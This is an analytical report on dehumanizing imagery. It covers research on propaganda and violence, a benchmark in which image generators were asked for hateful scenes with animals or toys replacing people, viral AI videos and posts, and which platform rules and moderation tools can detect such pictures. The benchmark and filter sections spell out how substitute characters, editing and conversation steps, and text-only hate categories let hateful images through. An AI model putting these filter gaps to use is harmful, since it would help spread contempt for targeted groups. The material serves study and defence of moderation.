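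A dehumanizing picture could also do harm through its effect on the people it targets, even if it persuades no one. *They See Us as Less Than Human* (Kteily and Hodson) reports ten studies with 3,440 participants, covering several real conflicts. People who thought another group saw theirs as less than human tended to dehumanize that group in return, and this was associated with greater support for aggression against it. A cartoon could still have this effect on the group it targets even if its makers' own side dismisses it as a joke.

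### Does it contribute to violence?

The laboratory study that comes closest to violence is an experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975), which Kteily and colleagues summarize. Participants played teachers who punished groups of students with electric shocks, and they chose stronger shocks for a group that the experimenter had earlier described in dehumanizing terms. The experiment measured behaviour, whereas the students who watched the police video gave ratings. But an experimenter in a laboratory has an authority that an anonymous picture online lacks.

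The effect may also depend on the motive for violence. Rai and colleagues (2017), whom Over cites, found that dehumanization increased violence committed for practical gain, but not violence that its perpetrators see as morally right. This complicates the usual view that dehumanizing propaganda promotes violence, because propagandists often present killing as justice or self-defence.

Outside the laboratory, Goff and colleagues examined 153 Philadelphia cases from 1979 to 1999 in which the defendant could have been sentenced to death. They counted how often the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s coverage used any of 35 words that raters had associated with apes, such as "hairy", "jungle" and "wild". Coverage of Black defendants averaged 8.5 such words per case, compared with 2.2 for White defendants. Among Black defendants, the average was 12.7 for those sentenced to death and 6.2 for those who were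 spared. The second comparison controlled for the number of articles, the severity of the crime, and the social standing of defendant and victim, among other factors.

Still, this is weak evidence that the words influenced juries. The list also includes "predator", "hunt" and "slaughter", which a reporter might use about any especially brutal killing, and a rating of severity may not fully capture brutality. The researchers searched coverage from the whole period, so some articles may have appeared after sentencing. Only 15 of the defendants were White, too few to show whether the same pattern held for them. Goff and colleagues note that the study was not a controlled experiment.

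In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for a link between propaganda and genocide. They collected everything that referred to Jews in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda, a total of 57,011 words in English translation, and counted the terms for mental states. Some terms concerned experience, the capacity to feel ("hurt", "enjoy"), and others concerned agency, the capacity to think and act on purpose ("plan", "think"). If dehumanization weakens moral restraint, the experience terms should have become rarer as the Holocaust approached.

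These words became rarer in passages about Jews between November 1927 and July 1941, which the study treats as the start of the Holocaust. Other passages in the same documents used them increasingly often, so the decline was not a general change in Nazi prose. The use of negative emotion words showed no trend, which counts against the explanation that the propaganda had simply become more hostile.

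Agency words such as "plans" and "evil" became more common in passages about Jews once the killing had begun. The study interprets this as demonization, the portrayal of an enemy as both clever and morally subhuman. This fits Over's point that propagandists attack their targets for human traits. But the sudden rise may have had little to do with Jews in particular, because agency words rose by almost the same amount in the other passages.

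Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive, which seems right. The decline in experience words was small and only modestly significant (p = 0.032), and the researchers tested many kinds of words without correcting for the number of tests. One person selected all the passages. Of the 210 months studied, 152 had too little text to use, and the gaps were worst before the Holocaust, when the decline took place. The study also covers only words, although the archive it draws on contains hundreds of posters and other items. Even with complete data, it could show how propagandists' language changed, but not whether that language led anyone to kill.

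Violence can also precede dehumanization. Kteily and colleagues found that blatant dehumanization rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and after the killing of Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London, both in 2013. Hostile pictures and violence could therefore appear together because attacks make people more willing to dehumanize the attackers' group.

Even proponents of dehumanization theory are cautious about cause and effect. Vaes and colleagues say that research on harm rarely draws causal conclusions, and that some of it treats dehumanization as a justification people adopt after the harm is done. Over replies that if dehumanization is only an excuse, it explains little about what causes the bias. Years of propaganda depicting people as vermin probably made killing easier, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

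### What a detector should look for

A platform can remove a picture that expresses contempt for a group without proof that the picture leads to violence. But a detector can't recognize that contempt just by looking for animals, because people also use animals in team mascots and affectionate nicknames.

An image can also liken a person to an animal without showing one. In 2018 the clothing company H&M ran an advertisement showing a young Black boy in a sweatshirt that read "coolest monkey in the jungle", then apologized and withdrew the picture after a public outcry. *Dehumanization and Perceptions of Immoral Intergroup Behavior* uses the advertisement as an example of the long history of likening Black people to other primates. If a White child had worn the same sweatshirt, most viewers would probably have seen only a joke about a lively boy.

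Some demeaning portrayals do not liken people to animals, even implicitly. According to *A superhumanization bias in Whites' perceptions of Blacks*, White participants were more likely to attribute superhuman capacities to Black people than to White people, and those who did were more likely to discount Black people's pain. A picture of a Black man with superhuman strength might look like praise and still encourage this indifference, though the study did not test such pictures.

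A detector therefore has to determine whom a picture is about and whether it portrays them with contempt. An animal in the picture is a useful clue, but it isn't enough to establish either.

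## How often do image generators make such pictures, and where do they spread?

When researchers asked current image generators for hateful scenes with animals or toys in place of people, 88% of the requests produced one. We can't tell from that figure how often ordinary users ask for such pictures. The evidence on where these pictures spread consists of cases that journalists and campaign groups happened to notice.

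### What generators do on request

The 88% comes from the generation half of *AnimalFarm*. To build the benchmark, Chu and colleagues gathered 792 images from 4chan's politics board in the first half of March 2026, without searching for any group or keyword. They kept an image only if two reviewers independently agreed that it demeaned a social group through a scene that someone could describe in words, and they excluded pictures that relied mainly on text. They wrote a description of each of the 35 images that met these criteria. They also chose 30 hateful images from Wikimedia Commons, the free media library.

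They then set three tasks. In the first, a generator received one of the 35 descriptions, in English or Chinese, with a cat, rabbit, fox, pig or Labubu as the character. In the second, it edited a Wikimedia image, replacing the people and keeping the scene. The third began with the same kind of edit, followed by a request to change the characters' poses. With three repetitions, the tasks produced 14,250 scheduled queries. The systems returned images for 92.1% of them, and human annotators judged 95.9% of those images hateful.

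The table gives the share of queries that produced a hateful picture. Some companies offer slightly different versions of a model for drawing and for editing, and the table groups these together.

| Model | From text | Editing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (Google) | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
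| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | 94.0% | 80.0% | not tested |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 98.7% | 87.3% | not tested |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | 98.7% | 88.0% | not tested |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 99.3% | 87.6% | not tested |
| Z-Image-Turbo (Alibaba) | 97.8% | not tested | not tested |

GPT Image 2 returned a picture for only 66.6% of text requests, while every other model did so for at least 96%. But all the pictures it returned were hateful, so it never responded with a tamer version of the scene.

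A model can have a low figure in the table because it returns fewer pictures or because fewer of its pictures are recognizably hateful. FLUX.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same score on editing. FLUX.2 returned a picture 99.1% of the time, but annotators found nothing recognizably hateful in about a fifth of the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a picture 85.6% of the time, and 93.2% of those pictures were hateful. Replacing the people in a scene evidently sometimes destroys its meaning, and across all the editing models this happened most often when cats replaced them.

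A missing picture isn't necessarily a refusal either. Chu and colleagues caution that they did not separate safety filtering from other reasons for getting no image. In the conversation task, they also skipped the second request whenever the first one failed, and counted both as producing nothing. So GPT Image 2 refused at most a third of the text requests. It returned a picture 54.3% of the time when the character was a pig, compared with 67.1% to 73.8% for the other characters. A filter might block more pig requests because pigs are a familiar symbol of greed and dirt, but the data do not establish the cause.

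The 95.9% figure also depends on the annotators' preparation. Before labelling, they studied the human version of each scene, so they knew which stereotype to look for. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but since nearly all the pictures were hateful, two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree about 91% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.562, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators rarely disagreed about explicit props such as a noose. They disagreed mostly about ambiguous cues such as an animal's clothes, which are the kind of cues subtle dehumanization relies on. Someone who came across these pictures in a feed, without the human versions for comparison, would probably recognize fewer of them as hateful.

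Far fewer hateful pictures got through in OpenAI's own test of the later GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. But that test covered hate in general and relied on automated labels, so we can't tell how much safer the later model is with scenes like these.

All of the benchmark's pictures derive from 65 scenes, and only one of the 30 Wikimedia images targets Muslims. The benchmark includes no rats, insects or apes. It is strong evidence that generators readily draw hateful scenes with substitute characters, but only indirect evidence about pictures that portray people as vermin or apes.

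### Primates on TikTok

Several of the most widely viewed cases had apes or monkeys as their main characters. Google released its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025, and clips that portrayed Black Americans as primates soon drew millions of views on TikTok. The American watchdog group Media Matters documented them in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*. In one, monkeys run wild through an Atlanta restaurant with fried chicken and watermelon, foods long used in racist caricatures of Black people. In another, which had 4 million views, a monkey in a pink wig and long acrylic nails talks about its probation officer. A third, with 5.3 million views, shows a car chase that ends with a monkey fleeing the police.

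The construction is the same as in David Low's wartime cartoons, where an animal stands in for the group and human props identify it. The on-screen text named a restaurant chain or an airline, or joked about AI, and left viewers to infer the target, which many did. One comment on the airline video, with over 2,000 likes, joked that even AI had "black fatigue". Viewers agreed less about whether the pictures were contemptuous. The Root, a Black American news site, found women in the comments under similar gorilla videos torn between offence and amusement. One of the TikTok accounts behind those videos had nearly 200,000 followers.

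Some of the clips carried a "Veo" label, and none contained a shot longer than eight seconds, which was Veo's limit at the time. BET's *Racist AI Trend* also names Veo 3 as the source of a video in the same style that had over a million views on Instagram. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok is being flooded with racist AI videos*, Google's rules prohibit such content, but it gets through because prompts are vague and the model is poor at recognizing racist tropes, such as monkeys in place of people.

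TikTok removed the videos for breaking its rules against dehumanizing racial and ethnic groups. The company told Ars Technica that it had banned more than half of the accounts before Media Matters published, and had since removed the rest. TikTok could eventually recognize these videos as violations, but it was too slow. Chu and colleagues cite 3.9 million views for the pink-wig video before it came down.

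Media Matters also found videos that portray South Asians as dirty. In one, which has 1.2 million views, a South Asian man runs screaming from a shower head and a bar of soap. Media Matters describes no dirt in the scene, so viewers have to infer the insult from the man's fear of washing. Another clip is much less subtle and shows South Asian men preparing food with their feet and serving bowls of mud alongside rats.

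The most popular anti-migrant video in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) had nearly 4 million views and contained a similar insult. South Asian people approach the shore in a small boat, and a white man with a megaphone tells them they can come in only if they promise to wear deodorant. Without the sound, the video would show people in a boat and a man shouting, so a filter that examined only the images would find little evidence of the insult. Five of the videos that the Bureau reviewed appeared to carry a Veo watermark, but it was unclear which tool made most of them. TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau contacted it. Many of those showed or celebrated violence against migrants, which is a separate reason for removal.

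Money partly explains why people make these videos. The Bureau found 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos while running a TikTok Shop, and TikTok confirmed that three of them had made sales. In Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025), the media researcher Rianna Walcott calls this outrage farming, in which the content need not be interesting or accurate as long as people watch it. A creator who only wants views has little reason to keep using monkeys. By March 2026 the characters in one viral wave were fruit and vegetables, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026), an automatically written entry in its log of AI incidents. The stereotypes the entry describes are openly sexist and racist but not necessarily dehumanizing. A filter that looked only for suspicious animals would have missed these videos.

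### Snakes in skullcaps

The largest collection of cases comes from India. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, by the Washington-based think tank Center for the Study of Organized Hate, analysed 1,326 AI-generated images and videos that targeted Muslims. They came from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Researchers checked each post by hand and sorted them into four main themes: conspiracy theories, exclusion and dehumanization, the sexualization of Muslim women, and violence made to look attractive.

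Some of the images show Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps. The cap identifies the target, just as Jewish stars did on the snake that *Der Stürmer* printed in 1939. The comparison is obvious, but only to viewers who know what the cap means.

Other images in the collection copy the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, which became a craze among users of image generators in March 2025. The Center argues that the gentle style made violent and hateful scenes palatable, even funny, to younger audiences. It did not test this on viewers, but posting spiked in March 2025. An earlier spike, in September 2024, coincided with a conspiracy theory that accused Muslims of sabotaging railways.

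The Center names Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E as tools that people use to make such images, but does not identify which of them generated the snake images. It also links the rise in posts from mid-2024 to easier access, since OpenAI had built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in autumn 2023.

Staff at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate reported 187 of the posts for breaking the platforms' rules, according to the Center's *New Report*, but only one was removed, on X. This failure differs from the slow removals on TikTok because once a user has reported a post, the platform no longer has to find it, only to judge it. However, the Center itself selected the 187 posts as violations, and they may not have been mostly animal images, so the figure is a poor guide to how platforms judge dehumanization in particular.

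The posts drew 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.1 million of these were views on X. The 462 posts on Instagram drew 1.8 million likes, comments and shares, compared with about 772,000 for the 509 posts on X.

The sample probably leaves out the subtlest material, because a post had to contain an explicit hateful reference to Muslim identity to qualify. A picture of a snake with no cap, caption or other clue would not have counted, even if the account's followers knew it represented Muslims.

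### The Obamas as apes

On the night of February 5, 2026, President Trump's account on Truth Social, the social network he owns, posted a 62-second video. Nearly all of it concerned false claims about voting machines in the 2020 election. At the 60-second mark, the smiling faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appeared on the bodies of two apes in a jungle while the song "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" played. The image fuses human and animal, the construction viewers can hardly miss, and its targets are two of the most recognizable people in the world.

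The White House first defended the post. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said it came from an internet meme showing Trump as King of the Jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told reporters to stop the "fake outrage". Barrow and Boak (2026) point out in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* that Disney's film is set on the savannah and has no great apes.

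But the meme did exist, and it showed both Black and white politicians as animals. Barrow and Boak traced the frames to an earlier video by a conservative meme maker, in which Joe Biden, who is white, is a primate eating a banana. According to an article in To Vima, the Illinois governor J. B. Pritzker, also white, appears in it too, and the meme shows Trump as a lion and Democrats as cartoon animals.

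This is the best point in the White House's favour, but it isn't a strong one. The video on Trump's account showed only the Obamas, not the white politicians. Depicting Biden as an ape is insulting, but depicting the Obamas as apes also draws on centuries of racists comparing Black people to apes. Dower made a similar argument about wartime drawings of Hitler. A filter that could recognize a human face on an ape's body, but not identify the person, would have to treat Biden and the Obamas alike.

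The White House deleted the post after about 12 hours, following criticism from both parties, including from Tim Scott, the Senate's only Black Republican, who called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House". Officials then blamed a staffer. An unnamed adviser says in Dawn that Trump had not seen the video before it was posted and ordered its removal once he had. But Fatimah and Sexton (2026), in *Trump removes racist video of Obamas after backlash*, quote Trump as saying that he had watched the beginning and passed it to staff to post. Trump declined to apologize. No filter or moderator plays any part in these accounts.

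It isn't certain that a generator made the scene, since people can paste a face onto an animal without one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1363* calls it "purportedly" AI-generated, and the tool is unknown.

### Sewage, rubbish and named people

Official accounts had already posted degrading AI images of individuals. In September 2025 the White House mocked a detained Guatemalan migrant with dwarfism by depicting him as a Labubu-style doll, according to the OECD's *White House Uses AI-Generated Image to Mock Detained Migrant, Sparking Outrage* (2025). Labubu is also one of the five characters in *AnimalFarm*, but Chu and colleagues used it to stand for groups and did not test pictures of individuals. Depicting a person as a toy is closer to Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanization than to the animalistic one.

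The following month Trump posted an AI video in which he flies a fighter jet and drops what appears to be excrement on protesters. Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid* identifies one of them as the liberal influencer Harry Sisson and reports that a White House account reposted the clip with laughing emojis. Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces* explains that the video used real footage of Sisson, which made the target clear. The Express Tribune's *AI-generated 'King Trump' dumps on ‘No Kings’ protestors from fighter jet* reports that the video carried its creator's watermark, and identifies the creator but not the software.

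In May 2026 Trump shared an AI picture of Barack Obama, Biden and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, wading in the Reflecting Pool in Washington. The caption was "Dumacrats Love Sewage" (The Washington Times, 2026). The caption associates the three politicians with filth. With it cropped off, the picture might pass for an affectionate joke.

Both examples surround named people with waste, so they fit the definition of filth framing. But they may not break a hate rule, because they attack people for their politics, which is not usually a protected characteristic. They also belong to a tradition of coarse political satire that many people would want a filter to allow.

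*Synthetic images of migrants in European capital stoke division online* (Lee, 2026), written for the Australian news agency AAP, examines pictures that are harder to excuse and harder to spot. After Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026, social media users shared images of migrants gathered among graffiti and rubbish at Budapest landmarks. Someone had used AI to alter real photographs of the sites. The people look fully human, and the images contain no animals or caricature. Lee found the images false, which is easier to prove than dehumanization. A genuine photograph of people beside uncollected rubbish could look just the same.

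### Why prevalence is unknown

None of these sources measures how common dehumanizing pictures are overall. Chu and colleagues sent only hateful requests, so their percentages describe how generators respond to people who want such pictures. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate chose accounts it already knew were hateful, and Nikkei Asia quotes a description of its sample as "only a microcosm" of what is online. Reporters tend to find videos that have already gone viral, so their counts leave out pictures that a filter stopped or that hardly anyone saw.

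TikTok told the Bureau that it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it. That figure can only include violations that TikTok knows about, so it leaves out any picture that neither its software nor its users recognize as hateful.

A proper estimate would require people to judge a random sample of uploads, which would be expensive. If one upload in 10,000 were dehumanizing, reviewers would have to look at about a million to find 100 examples. They would also need the context of each post to recognize the subtle ones. Counting with a detector would be much cheaper, but the best one that Chu and colleagues tested without modification missed about a quarter of their hateful images, and the count would leave out any images the detector missed.

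## Which filters are built to look for dehumanization at all?

Meta forbids pictures that compare Jewish people to rats, but several widely available image filters have no category for hate in pictures. Such a filter can't flag the kitchen cartoon as hateful, however accurate it is.

### What Meta forbids

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the standard for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is unusually specific about dehumanization. The more severe of its two tiers bans comparisons to "animals, pathogens, or other sub-human life forms", whether "in written or visual form". Its examples include cockroaches, locusts, microbes, devils and monsters. It also lists animal comparisons that racists have used against particular groups: apes for Black people, rats for Jews, pigs for Muslims and worms for Mexicans.

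The rule covers pictures that attack people for their immigration status or for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or nationality. The kitchen cartoon therefore breaks the rule if the rats stand for immigrants, even though that isn't explicit in the picture. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found under an earlier version of the standard that the ban on animal comparisons also covers implicit targeting.

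Meta's exceptions are harder to apply to pictures than to text. It does not protect groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes", or subgroups that make up less than half of a larger group. A writer can specify "smugglers" or "most immigrants", but a drawing of six rats doesn't show how many immigrants it refers to.

Meta also allows satire, but only when the post mocks or criticizes the hateful element itself. The kitchen cartoon would qualify if it mocked the man with the broom for being so afraid of foreigners that he sees them as rats. The drawing supports that reading about as well as the hostile one. Meta also lets people share hateful material to condemn or report on it if their intention is clear, which protects a historian who posts a *Der Stürmer* cover with an explanation.

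### Filth after January 2025

Filth used to be in the more severe tier as well. Meta's previous wording banned comparisons to feces, filth and disease, and gave the claim that a group "has bad hygiene" as an example. Meta deleted these items on January 7, 2025, according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. "Dirtiness" is now in the less severe tier, as a kind of insult.

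This change affects immigrants most, because Meta bans attacks based on immigration status only when they are more severe. Its rules still prohibit pictures showing immigrants as rats, but probably allow pictures showing them as dirty, unless the pictures also attack their ethnicity, nationality or religion.

Meta's training materials for the new rules mostly fit this reading. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes examples in which a post calling immigrants filthy is permitted, while posts calling Syrian refugees rodents and Hispanic people dirty are banned. But the materials also permit a post that calls Mexican immigrants trash, although "Mexican" is a nationality. Meta later told The Intercept that another example in the materials was a mistake. The reported examples are mainly written posts, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a picture.

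On this reading, the altered photographs of migrants among rubbish in Budapest could stay on Facebook, at least under the hate rules. The TikTok video of a South Asian man fleeing from soap would still violate those rules because it targets an ethnic group, but the violation would be less serious than before.

Schneider overstates some of the changes. For example, Schneider says Meta now allows comparing Black people to farm equipment, but Meta only moved that example to its list of banned stereotypes. Meta did delete its general ban on comparing women to household objects or property. The current rule on groups therefore covers Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanization much more thoroughly than portrayals of people as things.

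The Oversight Board later called Meta's hate speech policy changes "hastily announced". The board asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and to report on its progress every six months, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*.

### What image generators forbid

Companies that make image generators tend to use broader language. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". In April 2024, Microsoft's policy for Bing's Image Creator banned content that "attacks, denigrates, intimidates, degrades, targets, or excludes" people because of traits such as race or religion. A picture of an ethnic group as vermin surely degrades it, so Microsoft could remove one without a separate clause about animals. Ars Technica reported that Google's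 rules also prohibit videos like the ones that showed Black Americans as monkeys.

Broad wording lets a company act against a comparison nobody anticipated, such as one to fruit. But it gives engineers less guidance than Meta's list does about which pictures a classifier should flag.

### What public moderation tools can score

A company that doesn't want to build its own filter can use one online or download one. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint scores text and images from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. But OpenAI marks the hate and harassment categories "Text only", so an image sent without text automatically scores 0 in them.

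The model assigns that 0 without checking the picture for hate, so the most explicit Nazi caricature would get the same score as the kitchen cartoon. A hateful caption submitted as text could raise the score, but only because of its words. The violence category does accept images and might flag a picture of an extermination, but the kitchen cartoon contains no violence.

OpenAI knew about this gap when it launched the model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) listed six categories that worked on images, all covering violence, self-harm or sexual content, and said the company was working to add more. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June, lists the same six.

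Other tools don't check for hate at all. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that estimates how likely an image is to belong to each of five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. The original safety checker for Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, covered even less. Its developers did not document what it blocked, so researchers worked it out from the software. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reports 17 blocked concepts, all related to sex or nudity, and three more that made the filter stricter about pictures of children.

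Google also offers a downloadable guard model, trained on three policies covering sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content (ShieldGemma Team, *ShieldGemma 2*, 2025). The team tested it on UnsafeBench, a public collection of images in 11 categories that include hate and harassment, but kept only the images that matched the model's own policies. The results therefore don't measure how well the model detects hate.

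Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, has a hate category, but it covers only symbols. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* divides the label "Hate Symbols" into Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist. Rekognition could therefore flag a swastika on the kitchen wall, but it has no label for the rats. It also has no obvious label for the 1939 snake with Jewish stars, because the Star of David is not a hate symbol.

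Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, covers much more. Microsoft lists stereotyping, mocking, racism, and Nazi and Confederate symbols as kinds of hateful image, and gives antisemitic imagery as an example of the highest severity. A picture of Jews as rats clearly fits these definitions. But Microsoft includes "de-humanization" only in its definitions for text and for images combined with text, not for images alone.

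Microsoft's definitions could also cause false alarms. Microsoft gives representations of the "No Hate Speech" movement as an example of low-severity hate, because that level includes positive sentiments about identity groups. A customer who blocked everything from low severity upward might block anti-racist posters.

*LlavaGuard* (2024) presents an open guard model for images. Its policy prohibits "hateful, derogatory, or demeaning sentiments" about people because of traits such as race or religion. This is broad enough to include depicting people as vermin, but a model following the policy has to infer that.

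Three other tools come closer to the subject:

- **Llama Guard 3 Vision** has a hate category for responses that "demean or dehumanize" people. But according to *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), it judges either a user's messages or a chatbot's replies in a conversation about an image. Screening pictures that people upload without any conversation is a different task.
- **Amazon Bedrock Guardrails** can check images that users submit or that generators produce. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* includes content that would "dehumanize a person or group" because of identity in its definition of hate. Customers have to switch on the image filter themselves.
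- **SafeVision**, a research model, has the most direct definition. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, count "comparing certain groups to animals/objects" as hate.

Bedrock's image filters became generally available in March 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). Amazon offers one service that labels only hate symbols and another whose definition includes dehumanization. A customer who chose the first might not realize how little it covers.

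| Tool | Is hate a category for images? | Is dehumanization in the definition? | Only symbols? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | No, text only | No | Not applicable |
| Google SafeSearch | No | No | Not applicable |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Not by default | No | Not applicable |
| Original Stable Diffusion checker | No | No | Not applicable |
| Amazon Rekognition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Yes | Only for text and images with text | No |
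| LlavaGuard | Yes | Closest wording is "demeaning sentiments" | No |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Yes, within a conversation | Yes | No |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, if switched on | Yes | No |
| SafeVision | Yes | Yes, as comparisons to animals or objects | No |

A filter with a good definition of a category can still miss pictures that fit it. Xu and colleagues drew candidate images for SafeVision's training set from a huge web collection and kept one only if four vision-language models all classified it as fitting the category. Subtle pictures that any of the four missed were dropped, so SafeVision probably learned mostly from obvious cases. The team's second, more difficult benchmark has 15 categories, but none of them is called hate.

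Users of ShieldGemma 2 can add a missing category by writing their own policy, such as Meta's ban on comparing people to insects. But the ShieldGemma Team cautions that it did not fine-tune the model for other policies. It also trained the model with instructions to follow the exact wording of the policy and not interpret beyond it. That should reduce false alarms, but a policy against "comparing immigrants to rats" might then miss a picture with no visible immigrants. The team says the model's scope also excludes harm that arises from a picture and its overlaid text together, which would rule out many of the captioned cartoons in the propaganda archives.

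### Rules for individuals

Hate rules protect people as members of groups. A picture that shows one person as a pig because of a quarrel at work breaks no hate rule, so companies need separate harassment rules.

Meta's rules for individuals are in some ways stricter than its rules for groups. Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy bans dehumanizing comparisons, including visual ones, to inferior animals, insects, diseases and objects such as "trash, filth, feces". The ban protects private adults, minors and people with limited fame, such as journalists and activists. Meta still bans comparing a private person to filth, although it deleted the equivalent ban for groups. Private adults who report a post themselves can have even a comparison to a lion or tiger removed.

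Other adult public figures don't get this protection. Meta's category of public figures includes state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Meta gives them less protection so that users can criticize people in the news.

If the pictures from the last section appeared on Facebook, Meta's rules would divide them roughly as follows:

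| Picture | Likely result under the written rules |
|---|---|
| The Obamas as apes | Banned as hate, because Meta lists the comparison of Black people to apes |
| Joe Biden as a primate | Probably allowed, because he is a public figure and the comparison doesn't attack a protected characteristic |
| Obama, Biden and Pelosi in sewage | Probably allowed as an attack on politicians |
| A detained migrant as a doll | Probably banned, because the rule for individuals covers inanimate objects |
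| Excrement falling on Harry Sisson | Unclear |

It is unclear how Meta's rule for individuals applies to the Sisson video, partly because the influencer may or may not count as a full public figure. The rule covers comparisons, and it is also debatable whether dropping excrement on someone compares that person to excrement. Images that associate people with filth often just surround them with it. The same problem arises with groups, since a picture of people standing in rubbish may demean them without likening them to rubbish.

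To apply these rules, a filter would need information about who is in the picture and how famous that person is, and a face alone doesn't provide either. A platform might get some of this information from a caption or a tagged account, but a general-purpose image classifier that receives only the picture can't.

The public tools are also weaker on harassment than on hate. OpenAI's endpoint scores harassment only in text. Bedrock has a separate category for insults, but AWS defines it as demeaning language and rude hand gestures. Microsoft includes harassment and bullying in its hate category, so Azure could in principle flag a picture that degrades a private person.

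In 2025 OpenAI lifted ChatGPT's ban on drawing public figures such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and let those who objected opt out. The change allows more political satire, but OpenAI can no longer prevent degrading pictures of politicians simply by blocking all pictures of them.

### Filters inside commercial generators

The public tools are a poor guide to the filters inside commercial generators. OpenAI's free endpoint can't score hate in images, but the separate monitor in ChatGPT's image tool examines pictures as well as text. The endpoint's documentation therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT checks its pictures for hate.

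System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, give some information about these filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI removed pictures of "some hate symbols" from the training data for DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, and used more specific filters for certain kinds of material, including hateful imagery. Such filtering can make a generator worse at drawing a swastika. It does much less to prevent the kitchen cartoon, because a generator that has learned to draw rats, suitcases and kitchens from harmless pictures can still combine them.

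The newer system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the checks in more detail and gives figures for hate in general. However, a monitor could achieve those figures by reliably blocking slurs and Nazi symbols while letting through most images that portray people as vermin.

Microsoft discloses more about the models it hosts for other companies. By default, it applies Azure's four harm categories to models that customers deploy through one of its services, with a separate default setting for image models. Outsiders can therefore read the definitions these filters use, but they can't see how the underlying classifier learned to apply them.

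Outsiders learn more about the filters in ChatGPT or Gemini by requesting hateful pictures and counting how many come back, as Chu and colleagues did. But when no picture comes back, they can rarely tell which check blocked it.

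## How does each detection method decide?

A picture shows four men standing knee-deep in a sewer, surrounded by rats. Their hats and coats identify them as members of a religious minority. The picture contains no caption, symbol or violence. Unlike the kitchen cartoon, it shows its target openly, so the viewer only has to infer the comparison with vermin.

To classify this image correctly, a detector has to recognize who the men are, that rats and sewage surround them, and that the combination demeans them. It also has to let through a hard negative, a harmless image of four maintenance workers in helmets in the same sewer with the same rats. Some detection methods can't represent these differences at all.

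### Checking the request

The simplest prompt filter checks a request against a list of banned terms. "Rats" and the names of religions can't go on the list, because most requests that contain them are harmless. The filter could block requests that contain both, but then a teacher couldn't get an illustration for a lesson on Nazi propaganda.

A language model can do better because it processes the whole request, including how the men relate to the rats and anything the user writes about the picture's meaning. But it can't evaluate details the generator adds by itself, such as the men's faces.

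The wording of a request seems to affect what gets blocked. When Chu and colleagues requested the same scenes in English and Chinese, the share of requests for which GPT Image 2 returned a picture differed by more than 20 percentage points. For the other seven models, the difference was at most 2.2 points. The researchers could not establish the cause, but a check on finished images alone probably wouldn't produce such a large gap, because the scenes were the same.

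### Matching known images and symbols

A platform that has already removed a picture can recognize copies of it. The software computes a short string of bits, called a hash, from every upload and compares it with the hashes of banned images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Engineers design perceptual hashes so that pictures that look alike get similar strings. The software counts the differing bits and reports a match if there are few enough, so it can recognize resized or compressed copies.

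A hash doesn't identify the men, rats or sewers in an image. A newly generated sewer cartoon would have no banned copy to match. Once a moderator has banned the cartoon, matching applies that decision to every close copy, however subtle the meaning. This helps when one picture goes viral, but much less when people generate a new variation each time. Matching may also catch legitimate uses of the image, such as a historian's post about the cartoon.

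Symbol detectors are more flexible. Developers train them on many examples of a symbol, such as a swastika, so that they can find it on a flag, a wall or a sleeve. The sewer cartoon has no such symbol for them to find.

### Q16 and the shared space of images and text

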